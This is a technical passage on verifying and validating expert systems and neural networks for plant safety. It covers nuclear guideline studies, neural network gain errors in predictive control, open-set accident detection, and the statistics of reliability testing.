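Simulators test the sequence and timing of events, which a table of cases leaves out. A computer model of the plant supplies changing readings, the program gives its advice, and the model calculates what happens next. The Vienna participants urged developers to use full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole control room, wherever they could. However, a simulator contains only the physics its builders put in. If engineers had built one from what the Louisville managers knew, the runaway would have been missing from both the rules and the test.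 Records of real accidents are valuable because they can include events that neither the experts nor the modellers expected.

### The American nuclear guidelines

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made the most thorough attempt to turn these techniques into a procedure for nuclear plants. EPRI's 1988 method, report NP-5978, combined early research on expert systems with what its developers could borrow from conventional software. Few expert systems were then in use, particularly in critical applications. In 1990, *Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry applications* announced a follow-up project planned jointly by EPRI and the NRC. The project would focus mainly on certifying the knowledge base, which the planners expected to require new techniques.

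The contractor, Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), began with interviews, site visits and a literature search. SAIC's *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, which the NRC published in 1995 as NUREG/CR-6316, reports that developers of expert systems checked their work far less than developers of conventional software. Those who did check it almost always waited until the system was complete and then tried it on improvised cases. Meanwhile, researchers were working on tools for finding faults in rules, and SAIC identified four such methods that it had not found in its earlier review of conventional software.

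SAIC then ran an experiment to test whether such tools help people. Twenty participants spent three days looking for faults in two real nuclear expert systems, with ten people working on each. They came from three nuclear utilities, the NRC's training centre, a university and two contractors, one of which was SAIC. Each participant used four methods in turn. Some methods involved tracing requirements to items in the knowledge base, and others involved searching it directly for errors. Half the participants worked only by hand, and the other half also had the results of checking tools.

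The researchers had planted faults in both systems. According to Preece, the groups with tools found almost twice as many faults as the groups without, in 18 per cent less time and with half as many false alarms. Groups using VERITE, an enhanced version of COVER, found 59 per cent of the faults, and groups using MetaCheck found 69 per cent. MetaCheck was not a working program; the researchers simulated the results of an improved tool that used extra engineering information about the two systems. Its higher score suggests that a checking tool works better when it has information about the plant as well as the logic.

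The experiment is good evidence that people find more faults with tools than by reading the rules unaided, although it covered only five people per group and two knowledge bases. Even with the best tool, participants missed about three faults in ten. The experiment did not compare the tools with running the system on test cases, but a University of Minnesota study did, using a system with 41 rules. Tests based on the system's required functions found between 62 and 92 per cent of planted faults, depending on the stage of development at which the fault arose. A simple rule checker found between 19 and 38 per cent. But that system was small enough to test exhaustively, and the checker compared rules only in pairs.

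The best argument for combining methods comes from the University of Savoie in France, where researchers ran two rule checkers and a test generator on three faulty versions of a 207-rule system for diagnosing aerospace faults. Together the three tools found at least 61 per cent of the faults in each version. Fewer than 29 per cent of those faults were found by more than one tool, so dropping any one tool would have meant missing many of them. Preece still judged the evidence on all such methods sparse.

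### Choosing scenarios

A validation scenario is a realistic run of the complete system in a situation known to be difficult. Mirsky, Hayes and Miller (1995), in the volume of the *Guidelines* on validation scenarios, found no standard, regulation or guideline on which scenarios to choose or how many, so they collected 39 cases in which the nuclear industry had validated conventional software. Most used between 10 and 70 scenarios, but the number ranged from 2 to more than 3,800. Mirsky and colleagues sorted the scenarios into six types and ranked the first five below by how closely each represents a real plant.

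| Type | Source of the expected answer | Main weakness | Share of uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Measurements at a working plant | Mostly covers normal operation | 27% |
| Test | An experimental facility | Usually smaller than a real plant | 20% |
| Basics | A textbook calculation | Usually too simple | 6% |
| Code | Other accepted software | That software may be wrong | 9% |
| Licensing | Accidents that regulators want analysed | Conservative and not realistic | 33% |
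| Regression | Earlier tests, repeated after a change | Depends on the quality of the earlier tests | 5% |

The industry relied most on licensing scenarios, which come last in this ranking. These scenarios specify an accident but include no measurements, so engineers can only compare the program's answer with that of other approved software. This comparison won't reveal an error that both programs share.

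Mirsky and colleagues applied their selection procedure to the two expert systems from the experiment. System A helped operators of boiling water reactors select and follow emergency procedures. SAIC worked with an early generic version, and the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan had installed a later one. The procedure called for 12 to 20 scenarios, and Mirsky and colleagues chose 16. Six were real events, including a partial failure to shut down the reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama. The other ten were licensing scenarios, because the team judged no test-facility, textbook or software comparison suitable.

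System B served the NRC's emergency centre, where it reported whether a pressurised water reactor's critical safety functions, such as removing heat, were still intact. It received 26 scenarios: eight real events, six textbook cases and twelve licensing accidents. One of the real events was the loss of all feedwater at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985.

Mirsky and colleagues called the procedure effective, meaning that it had produced suitable lists. They reported no results from running either system on the scenarios. An experienced nuclear engineer still had to make the final selection, and the researchers found no way to measure whether a set of scenarios was adequate. Well-documented accidents were also scarce. US plants sent the NRC about 1,900 event reports in 1991, which led to only 16 special investigations.

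They also proposed generating scenarios from the rule graph itself. A program would follow one path through the rules and describe each step in words, such as "the reactor is hot, the pump is off and the valve is closed", together with the resulting advice. An expert would judge whether the situation was possible and the advice sensible. The program could also add or remove a condition to see whether the expert noticed, which would help reveal rules that were too broad or too narrow. An expert might review hundreds of situations this way in the time one simulator run takes. But nobody had yet built the program, and its paths would contain only conditions already in the rules.

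### How far this answered the objections

By the mid-1990s developers had working tools that used logic checks to find conflicts, gaps and loops, and evidence that the tools helped. This resolved much of the complaint that nobody knew how to verify a large knowledge base, but only for rules with a clear logical meaning. Preece and colleagues left out rules that carry degrees of certainty, although the Argentine researchers had wanted a licensed program to take account of confidence. Preece and colleagues also thought that little could be done for knowledge bases that mix rules with ordinary program code.

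The rule graph also helps with unpredictable response times. KB-Reducer puts rules that use only plant readings on level 0 and every other rule one level above the highest rule it depends on. If there are no loops, a simple inference engine needs at most one scan per level, plus one to confirm that nothing new follows. A thousand rules need at most 6,000 rule checks if they sit on five levels, but up to about a million if they form a single chain. Developers can calculate this worst case in advance, but they still have to deal with delays in the computer and its data links.

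Failed sensors still made the number of cases a problem. If each of the 20 conditions can also be unknown, the million cases become about 3.5 billion. Dividing the conditions into four independent groups of five would reduce this to 972, so a good division helps even more than it does when every sensor works.

The guidelines addressed least well the objection that emergencies are hard to specify. Mirsky and colleagues restricted scenarios to the intended range of use and left more extreme conditions to earlier tests. System A avoided much of the difficulty only because it followed written emergency procedures, so examiners could compare its advice with an approved text. Mirsky and colleagues also had less confidence in their guidance for the most critical class of software, which would include an emergency controller, than in their guidance for the two classes below it.

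Tracing requirements to rules partly answered the question of responsibility. An investigator can use it to find out why a rule is there, but it does not determine how a program should weigh a release of radioactive gas against the risk to the containment building.

### Rules combined with learned parts

Many of these methods still work when a system combines rules with a neural network, but mainly on the rules. Suppose a network reads a dozen sensors and decides whether the reactor in the pump example counts as hot. An engineer can still check the table's eight cases and find the conflict and the gap. But the logic check cannot show how often the network is wrong, because the network's weights are not statements that a tool could compare.

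The table can show how an error by the network would lead to a wrong action. If the reactor is hot, the pump is off and the valve is open, the plant is in case 3 and needs the pump on. If the network wrongly classifies the reactor as not hot, the program applies case 7 and leaves the pump off. An engineer can compare every pair of cases that differ only in the network's output to see which actions depend on it, and add a plain temperature limit wherever that dependence is too dangerous.

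Dividing the knowledge base is harder to justify when a network takes all 20 conditions as inputs. The network connects the four groups, so 128 cases no longer cover them, even if every remaining rule stays within its group. To keep the number of cases this small, developers would need a separate network for each group, with no inputs from the others.

Scenario tests carry over best to neural networks because, as Mirsky and colleagues point out, they test what a system does regardless of its structure or how people built it. Each successful run is weaker evidence for a network, though, because an engineer cannot read the rule behind the answer and judge where else it would apply. Regression tests are also less informative after retraining. Mirsky and colleagues recommended repeating a modest number of cases after a small change, assuming that most of the program was unchanged. Retraining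 can alter every weight in a network, so a plant would have to validate the retrained network again as new software.

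## Why trained neural networks were harder to check

An engineer who finds two conflicting rules in an expert system can ask who wrote them and correct one, but a trained neural network has no written rules to correct. Its only specification is a set of examples, each giving the right answer for one recorded situation. Fitting the network to those examples also determines its output in every other situation, where no right answer was specified.

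Reifman's 1997 survey of 34 publications, *Neural Networks and their Application to Nuclear Power Plant Diagnosis*, cites a proof that a network with enough units can approximate virtually any function as closely as desired. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and a great many functions can fit the same examples closely yet differ elsewhere. Nabney and colleagues therefore considered a network's output reliable only where the training examples were dense enough to constrain the function.

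Accidents provide the fewest examples. A plant that logs its sensors once a minute collects 525,600 sets of readings a year, and an accident as long as the one in Louisville would account for 18 of them. A network that always returned "normal" would be right for 99.997 per cent of that year but would miss the explosion.

### A valve that moves the wrong way

Plants also leave familiar conditions on purpose. Polymer plants do so whenever they switch between grades of plastic, which some do every few days. Turner's *Automated product grade transitions* (2007) ranked these changes as the most safety-critical procedures in manufacturing after start-up and shutdown, and argued that neural networks should not be involved, directly or indirectly, in moving valves during them.

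In model predictive control, a standard method in the process industries, the controller uses a model of the plant, here a neural network, to calculate which valve movements will bring the product to its target. It makes the first movement, takes new readings and calculates again. The calculation depends most on the model's slope, or gain, which is how much the output changes for each unit of valve movement. But a network is usually trained to predict the output, and it can do that well and still get the gain wrong.

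If the true relation is output = 2 × valve position, the true slope is +2, and the outputs at positions 1.0 and 1.1 should be 2.0 and 2.2. A network that gives 2.125 and 2.075 is wrong by about 6 per cent at each point, which could easily pass as measurement noise, but its slope between the two points is (2.075 − 2.125) ÷ 0.1 = −0.5.

Now suppose the output is 1 unit below target. A simple controller divides the error by the model's slope to find the valve movement. With a slope of −0.5, it moves the valve by 1 ÷ (−0.5) = −2. In the real plant, this changes the output by 2 × (−2) = −4, so the error grows from 1 to 5. The next correction moves the valve by −10, and the error grows to 25. The table shows what the same controller does with other model slopes.

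| Model's slope | Valve movement | Real change in output | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 (correct) | +0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| +4 | +0.25 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| +0.5 | +2 | +4 | −3 |
| +0.01 | +100 | +200 | −199 |
| −0.5 | −2 | −4 | 5 |

A slope that is too steep only slows the correction, but one that is much too shallow makes the controller overshoot, even if its sign is right. Industrial controllers limit how far a valve can move at each step. This prevents the largest movements, but if the slope has the wrong sign, the valve still moves steadily in the wrong direction.

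Neural networks are prone to both faults, according to Turner and Guiver in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*. The usual S-shaped unit flattens at both ends, so a network of such units has regions where its slope is almost zero and the calculated valve movement is enormous. They also plotted the slope of a network that had been trained on real plant data until its error on separate test data was lowest. The slope followed the distribution of the training data and bore little relation to the process. Ordinary tests of the network's predictions would not have revealed this.

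### Limiting the slope

Engineers often know the direction of an effect but not its exact size. For example, they may know that feeding more hydrogen to a polypropylene reactor makes the molten plastic flow more easily. Turner and Guiver built this knowledge into the network. In their example, each unit computes log(cosh x) + 1.1x instead of an S-shaped curve. The slope of log(cosh x) is tanh x, which always lies between −1 and 1, so the unit's slope lies between 0.1 and 2.1. For a whole network, sums of products of the weights give an upper and a lower limit on the slope, and the training program can keep both within a range the engineer chooses. Far from the training data, the function becomes a straight line.

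In the example above, a range of 1.5 to 3 would ensure that every correction cuts the error to a third or less. This guarantee covers every input, including those missing from the data, so it supplies part of the specification that the examples left out. But the engineer has to choose the range correctly. Some slopes change sign, as when a reactor's yield rises with temperature up to a point and then falls. A straight line also poorly approximates a runaway reaction, which speeds up as it heats.

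Separate limits on each slope may also fail when several valves affect several outputs. Suppose valve A raises two outputs by 2 each, while valve B raises them by 1 and 1.01. All four numbers look reasonable, but the valves have almost the same effect, so the controller would have to move valve A by 50.5 and valve B by −100 to raise only the first output by 1. Turner and Guiver warned that simple limits on a network's slopes do not prevent this problem. Their own design would prevent it only if its limits were tight enough to exclude such combinations.

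Turner and Guiver worked for Aspentech, which had a patent pending on the remedy and sold it in a controller called Aspen Apollo. They reported more than 30 uses of the network in polymer production and quoted a satisfied customer, but the grade changes they plotted were simulated.

Pavilion Technologies, a rival supplier, had contrary evidence. *Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*, by Piche, Keeler and colleagues, reported more than 50 industrial applications of a controller built around an ordinary neural network. One ran a Chevron polyethylene reactor in Texas, where some slopes varied by a factor of ten or more. In two years of use, the average grade change took half as long as before and unscheduled shutdowns stopped. These are also a vendor's figures, but they are hard to reconcile with Turner's claim that networks are wholly unsuitable for the job.

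The two companies' approaches differed less than their claims suggest. Pavilion's customers could set limits on the slopes at the start and end of each change, and its software included a method from *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints* (Hartman, 2000). Turner and Guiver objected that this method checks the slope at only a tiny sample of the possible inputs. Such a check may be enough for routine production within a well-recorded range, but it is much weaker evidence of how the network will behave during a disturbance, when the plant may reach inputs outside the sample.

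### Recognising unfamiliar readings

Limiting the slope does not make a network's answer correct, so a plant also needs some warning that an answer is unreliable. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, proposed measuring how much each new input differs from the training data, and demonstrated the measure on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. A simple version places a bell-shaped bump over each training example and averages their heights at the new reading x:

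s(x) = (1/N) Σ exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / 2h²)

Here N is the number of examples, xᵢ is the i-th example and h sets the width of the bumps. Suppose the training pressures were 11, 12 and 13 psig and h is 1 psi. A reading of 12 scores 0.74, a reading of 15 scores 0.05, and a reading of 16 scores 0.004. If a score below 0.01 triggers a warning not to trust the network, the warning comes by 16 psig, well below the 34 psig at which the Louisville computer shut off the steam.

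This method has several weaknesses. A pressure sensor stuck at 12 psig would score 0.74 throughout an explosion. Two accidents can also produce nearly the same readings, so an unfamiliar one may look familiar. With many sensors, it is hard to define what counts as close. If an engineer divides each of 19 signals into 16 bands, there are about 7.6 × 10²² combinations, and any practical set of examples leaves almost all of them empty. Fewer combinations occur in practice because real signals move together, but the measure then has to capture those relationships.

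Even a perfect novelty detector can only warn operators not to rely on the network. Since rare accidents produce the inputs least like the training data, a network with a good detector would give no advice in many of the emergencies where operators most need it. That is safer than giving wrong advice with high confidence, but it makes the network of little use.

Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, combined a model of the input data with a classifier so that the system could weigh known faults against the possibility of an unknown one. This calculation requires an estimate of how likely the data would be under an unknown fault, but there are no records of unforeseen accidents from which to make that estimate.

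### Diagnosing accidents missing from the training data

Nuclear researchers met this problem early because an ordinary classifier has to choose among the accidents in its training data. Reifman warned that it might misidentify a new type of transient with high confidence. Developers would have to anticipate every scenario, and adding one generally meant training the whole system again. Combinations of faults added many more scenarios, since 20 single faults give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Reifman found only one effort in the nuclear community to study how to verify and validate these networks.

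*Pattern Recognition Techniques for Transient Detection to Enhance Nuclear Reactors' Operational Safety*, by Attieh, Gribok and colleagues, describes a promising system that was still far from covering a plant's needs. Operators in the United States had to be able to identify about 36 accidents and transients, of which the researchers chose eight. They simulated each at three severities and two power levels, using the training simulator for the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, and trained one network per accident to return 1 for that accident and 0 for everything else. The networks could tell six of the eight apart. The other two, losses of coolant from the hot and the cold side of the reactor circuit, produced such similar signals that the researchers merged them. The researchers called the results excellent, but had not yet tested the system on noisy data or on any data outside the training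 set.

An alternative was to let the classifier return "don't know". Bartal, Lin and Uhrig (1995) pointed out that the most popular type of network did not measure how close a new case was to its training data. They used a type that did, and demonstrated it on simulated data from the San Onofre plant in California.

In *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models*, Kim, Chae and Koo (2024) tested how well such a warning works for accidents left out of the training data. They simulated three accidents at a pressurised water reactor: a loss of coolant, a ruptured steam generator tube and a broken main steam line. They trained networks on two of the three and tested whether a method called OpenMax would flag the third as unknown.

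OpenMax adjusts the scores that a network gives each known accident before converting them to probabilities. Suppose the scores are 6 for loss of coolant and 1 for tube rupture. The usual conversion divides e⁶ by e⁶ + e¹, which makes loss of coolant 99 per cent likely, however strange the readings are. OpenMax compares the scores with the average scores for each known accident in training. It converts each distance to a weight between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the new case is unusually far away. It then moves that share of each score to a new category, "unknown".

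If the case is far from both accidents, with weights of 0.9, the scores become 0.6 for loss of coolant, 0.1 for tube rupture and 6.3 for unknown, which gives "unknown" a probability of over 99 per cent. If the case happens to lie nearer to the loss-of-coolant average, with a weight of 0.4 for that accident, loss of coolant is still the most probable, at 56 per cent.

Kim and colleagues repeated the test with three activation functions, the formulas that determine each unit's output. Before the researchers added OpenMax, all nine networks correctly classified every test case of the accidents they had been trained on. The table shows how often OpenMax then flagged the accident left out of training.

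| Accident left out | ELU | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main steam line break | 99.06% | 89.38% | 37.77% |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Loss of coolant | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the ReLU activation function, the system failed to flag 62 per cent of the steam line break cases, although the same network had a perfect score on the accidents it was trained to recognise. Kim and colleagues could not yet explain why the activation function mattered so much.

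The better figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried different values of an OpenMax setting on the left-out accident and reported the best result. The setting controls how readily OpenMax answers "unknown". A plant could not tune it this way for an accident that nobody had foreseen. Kim and colleagues suggest choosing the setting by treating a known accident as unknown. But their results show that a developer who did this only with tube ruptures and losses of coolant would have seen 100 per cent for all three activation functions, and would have had no reason to avoid ReLU.

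The perfect scores on familiar accidents should also be treated with some caution. The researchers cut each simulated accident into 31 overlapping five-minute windows, starting ten seconds apart, and divided them between training and testing, so many test windows were probably almost identical to training windows. The earliest window ended ten minutes after the reactor trip, which is late for a fast accident.

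### Failed sensors and estimates of confidence

Most of the studies Reifman surveyed added noise to the signals and found that networks could still classify transients with about 10 per cent noise. A failed sensor is a different problem because its reading can be steady and plausible but wrong. Choi and Lee (2020), in *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations*, noted that existing methods detected sensor errors in normal operation but not in emergencies. After a reactor trip, nearly every reading changes sharply, so a faulty one no longer stands out. Choi and Lee trained a network on simulated emergencies with artificial sensor errors to score the soundness of each sensor. The scores help only if the real emergency resembles the simulated ones, and the diagnosis itself depends on the same condition.

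Other researchers tried to make the network estimate its own reliability. *Nuclear power plant fault-diagnosis using artificial neural networks*, an early study on the San Onofre training simulator, used a second stage of learning to predict the error in the diagnosis. *Nuclear power plant fault diagnosis using neural networks with error estimation* later described a scheme that needed much less computing and gave a useful measure of whether a diagnosis was valid. An operator could use such an estimate to decide when to look for other evidence. However, the estimate is also learned, so it can be wrong in conditions the training data did not cover, for the same reason as the diagnosis.

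### The Aston and Lloyd's Register trials

Nabney and colleagues found an example of this when they tried their assessment guidelines on Questar, a medical product that used a neural network to track sleep from brain signals. Its developers had tested it thoroughly, on 7,200 samples and under clinical conditions. They had also calculated error bars to show how far each output could be trusted, but these were unreliable on new data. The network tended to classify unfamiliar signals as wakefulness, and the product had no monitor to detect such signals. A control room program with a similar fault might classify unfamiliar readings as normal operation.

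The second trial was of an engine controller at an early stage of development. A neural network was to replace tables of ignition and fuel settings that engineers had filled in by experiment, with many gaps. The assessors found that the technical work was good, but that the developers had not ranked their objectives or checked an assumption about noise in the data. Neither project's specification included numerical performance targets.

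The guidelines treat the training data as part of the program, to be controlled like any other project document. They also require developers to record the random numbers used in training so that others can repeat it. The software that runs a network is small and conventional, so assessors can check it by existing methods. It is much harder to establish whether the data represent the real problem, and Nabney and colleagues knew of few objective tests for this.

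The researchers concluded that a carefully developed network could be verified and validated about as effectively as conventional software. Their evidence was thin. Neither application was a process plant, Aston University had helped to develop the engine controller it was assessing, and networks that act directly on a plant were left for later work. The trials showed that an assessor can find serious weaknesses in a network project, but not that a project without such weaknesses would be safe in an emergency.

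### Four safety criteria

Kurd and Kelly thought that good test results would never be enough for the most critical uses. In *Establishing safety criteria for artificial neural networks*, they proposed four properties that a developer should argue the network has, partly by analysing the network itself. The last column below relates each property to the difficulties described above.

| Criterion | Suggested support | Remaining difficulty |
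|---|---|---|
| The network computes the intended function, or a safe part of it | Analysis of what individual units and weights do | In most networks, single weights have no separate meaning |
| Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, and new learning does not spoil old answers | Limits on what learning may change | A network with fixed weights cannot adapt when the plant changes |
| It tolerates faulty inputs | Detecting and suppressing inputs outside the specified range | A faulty reading can lie within the range |
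| It never produces a hazardous output | Monitors or limits on the output | Somebody has to define which outputs are hazardous in each state of the plant |

Kurd and Kelly accepted that these criteria could reduce performance. For example, the simplest way to meet the second is to allow learning during development and forbid it in use. Limiting a network's slopes also gives up some freedom to fit the data, but it lets an engineer state something about the network's behaviour for every input. The criteria list what to prove, and Kurd and Kelly left the detailed arguments for each to others.

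### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods still rely largely on distance from known examples. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) describes a system that labels a fault unknown if it lies more than three standard deviations from the nearest known type, or if its distance to that type is more than 0.3 times its distance to the next nearest, which leaves no clear match. The researchers chose 0.3 by trying different values. They report that the system reliably rejects unknown faults, but their data include a standard set of bearing recordings with ten conditions, one healthy and nine damaged. A bearing is a single component, whereas a plant accident involves many components that affect one another.

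Uncertainty estimates can still fail when an unknown case closely resembles a known one. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) describes a general method, not specific to plants, that makes small changes to a network's weights and measures how much the output varies. The method separates many known and unknown cases, and the researchers attribute its failures on similar cases to overlap in the data, not to the estimate. They add a further detection stage to deal with these cases. No such stage could separate two accidents that produce identical sensor readings, so the plant would need another sensor to tell them apart.

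*CTF4Nuclear* (Price, Riva and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter benchmark for comparing learning methods in nuclear engineering. Price, Riva and colleagues say that researchers usually choose their own test data and can see the answers, which encourages optimistic reports, so their benchmark keeps the answers hidden. The first results cover twelve tasks on a simulated molten salt reactor, such as forecasting from noisy or limited data, with a maximum score of 100. A baseline that assumed the last reading would never change scored 63 on average. Only PyKoopman, a regression technique, did better, with 71. An LSTM, a common type of network for data that change over time, scored 50.

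One of the benchmark's tasks scores forecasts for conditions outside the range of the training data, although the benchmark does not test whether a method recognises unfamiliar inputs. The LSTM scored 59 for new conditions within the range and 30 outside it. DeepONet, another neural network, fell from 28 to 5. Three newer methods scored between 91 and 93 outside the range, so a sharp drop is not inevitable. However, a forecast that assumed no change also scored 91, because this simulated reactor changes slowly. High scores on such a task are little evidence of how a method would perform in a fast accident, in which the last reading soon becomes useless.

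## How much reliability testing can show

Assessors can test a program's reliability without following its reasoning, by counting how often it fails on realistic demands. If it handles enough of them correctly, they can calculate an upper limit on its likely failure rate. The calculation is the same for an expert system, a neural network and a relay, so it is attractive for programs that nobody can inspect line by line.

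A trained network's probability of failure on demand is the chance that the next demand produces readings that the network gets wrong. A network with fixed weights normally returns the same output for the same readings, but its failures can still be given a probability because demands arrive by chance.

### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a program fails on each demand with an unknown probability p. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor chooses n so that a program with an unacceptable p would rarely pass them all. For a confidence level C, "rarely" means with a probability of at most 1 − C:

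(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For 95 per cent confidence and p = 0.001, the required number of tests is −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995. Dividing 3 by p gives a good approximation. The table gives the number of tests for the upper limits of SIL 1 to SIL 4.

| Claimed failure probability | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
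| 0.1 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

Mirsky and colleagues chose 16 scenarios to test an expert system. By this measure, even if they had drawn the scenarios at random, a perfect score would support only the claim that the system's failure probability is at most 0.17.

The last column comes from the probability of seeing at most one failure, (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which again must not exceed 0.05. Allowing one failure raises the number of tests needed by more than half. The assessor also has to decide in advance how many failures to allow. Suppose a team plans 2,995 tests but carries on to 4,742 if it sees one failure. A program that fails on average once in 1,000 demands can then pass with no failures in the first 2,995 tests, or with one failure in those and none in the rest, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to 7.6 per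 cent.

Engineers who see a failure usually repair the program. The result is a different program, so without further evidence about the repair, the count starts again from zero.

The 95 per cent means that a program with a failure probability of 0.001 would pass all 2,995 tests only one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a program which has passed is good enough, because that also depends on how likely the program was to be good enough before the tests.

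### Conditions behind the count

The tests have to be independent. Suppose a team runs 100 slight variations of each of 30 distinct accidents, for 3,000 results. If the program always handles either all the variations of an accident or none of them, the team has effectively done only 30 tests, which support a claimed failure probability of about 0.1 instead of 0.001. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that there are often good reasons to expect software failures to be correlated, and cite earlier results in which small departures from independence significantly affected the conclusion.

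The system also has to stay the same. Retraining the network restarts the count, and so does replacing a sensor with a slower one, because that changes the network's input.

The hardest condition to meet is a correct operating profile, the range of situations the program will meet and how often each occurs. Suppose a program misses 1 in 10,000 slow losses of cooling but 1 in 20 stuck vent valves. If stuck valves make up a tenth of real demands and cooling losses the rest, its failure probability is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.005. If the team believes stuck valves are only a hundredth of demands and tests on that mixture, the failure probability in testing is about 0.0006. The program then has a one in six chance of passing 2,995 tests and supporting a claimed failure probability of 0.001, although its failure probability in the plant is five times higher than claimed.

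The operational profile for a safety function has to describe demands, the situations in which the function must act, rather than ordinary operation. The shortage of accident records therefore makes programs hard to test as well as to train.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 explain how little testing can prove about life-critical software. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* with aircraft in mind, where the usual target is one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. For a system that runs continuously, the 3-divided-by-p shortcut gives the number of failure-free test hours needed, which for this target is 3 billion, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than three centuries.

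Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to avoid this much testing. The first, extrapolating from the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers remove bugs, still required too much testing. The second was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting. If the versions fail independently, each needs only modest reliability. But showing that they fail independently at such low failure rates takes as much testing as before, and in experiments separately written versions had sometimes failed on the same inputs.

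Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what someone who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after a long run without failure. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, the chance that a program which has passed n tests will pass the next m is

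(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

When m equals n, this probability is just over one half. A record of 2,995 successes therefore gives roughly even odds of 2,995 more. To be nearly certain of a long run of future successes, an assessor needs a much longer record of past ones or some other reason for confidence.

Plants face the same difficulty when a learned controller runs continuously. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) says such a system would need 3 million failure-free hours of service for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, or about 340 and 34,000 years. Several plants can pool their hours only if their systems are alike and work in similar environments. Braband and Schäbe, who worked for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, concluded that assessors would also have to analyse the model itself.

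Reliability is easier to test for emergency shutdowns, because supporting a claim of 0.01 or 0.001 failures per demand takes hundreds or thousands of tests rather than billions of hours. The 1993 arguments do not rule out such claims. But at one real demand a year, 2,995 tests would take 2,995 years, so in practice nearly all of the tests have to use artificial demands.

### Adding other evidence to the tests

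Assessors usually have some opinion of a program before they test it. According to Salako and Muhammad, they may know that the program has worked well elsewhere, that analysts have checked parts of its code in detail, or that its developers are competent and careful. Bayesian inference combines such beliefs with the test results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reviews the standard calculation, in which the assessor's confidence that the program meets a limit is the probability that it meets the limit and passes all n tests, divided by the probability that it passes all n tests.

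This needs a full prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible value of p before testing, which few people could justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every distribution consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident, before testing, that p is at most 0.0001, and has no view about the other 10 per cent. The claim to support is that p is at most 0.001. The worst case puts the 90 per cent at exactly 0.0001 and the doubtful 10 per cent just above 0.001, where it breaks the limit but is hardest to expose. After n successful tests, the confidence in the claim is

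0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

This calculation reaches 95 per cent confidence after 830 tests, instead of the 2,995 needed in the ordinary calculation with no prior evidence. An assessor who was only 50 per cent confident at the start would need 3,270 tests, so prior evidence this weak does not reduce the testing required.

The worst case depends on the claim being assessed, and Salako and Muhammad derive it for the claim that the program will handle the next m demands without a failure. With the same 90 per cent belief, 2,995 successful tests and 100 future demands, the worst case puts the doubtful 10 per cent at a failure probability of about 0.00044, because a much worse program would probably have failed during testing and a much better one would rarely fail afterwards. The worst-case chance of handling all 100 demands is then 98.9 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent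 before any tests. More tests could not raise it above 99.0 per cent, because the assessor had no evidence for a failure probability below 0.0001.

Conservative inference guards well against assessors choosing an overly favourable prior. It cannot supply the 90 per cent figure, however, and the evidence for that figure is weakest for a new accident-management program. Such a program has no service record, few comparable predecessors and, if it is a neural network, little code that analysts could use to work out how it behaves.

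A plant can also combine layers of protection so that each one can be less reliable. Showing that a layer has a failure probability of 0.01 takes 299 successful tests. If two such layers fail independently, they will fail together only once in 10,000 demands, and showing this by testing the pair directly would take 29,956 successful runs. But the reduction in testing depends entirely on independence, which separate tests of each layer cannot show, and a common cause of failure such as a shared sensor could cancel most of it.

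Braband and Schäbe propose similar arithmetic within a single safety function, where the AI gets part of the function's allowance for random dangerous failures. In the SIL 2 example from Omron's method, the whole shutdown is allowed to fail five times in 1,000 demands. If nine tenths of that allowance goes to the sensor and valve, the AI is allowed only five failures in 10,000 demands and needs 5,990 successful tests, compared with 598 for the full allowance.

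### Testing on a simulator

A simulator makes it practical to run thousands of tests, but any claim about the real plant must then allow for the simulator's errors. Suppose a program fails in at most a fraction p of simulated demands, and that in a fraction e of real demands the simulator would show a success where the plant would have an accident. The real failure probability can then be as high as p + e. With p = 0.001 and e = 0.01, the team can claim only that the failure probability is at most 0.011. A million more simulated runs could bring p close to zero, but this upper limit would still be about 0.01.

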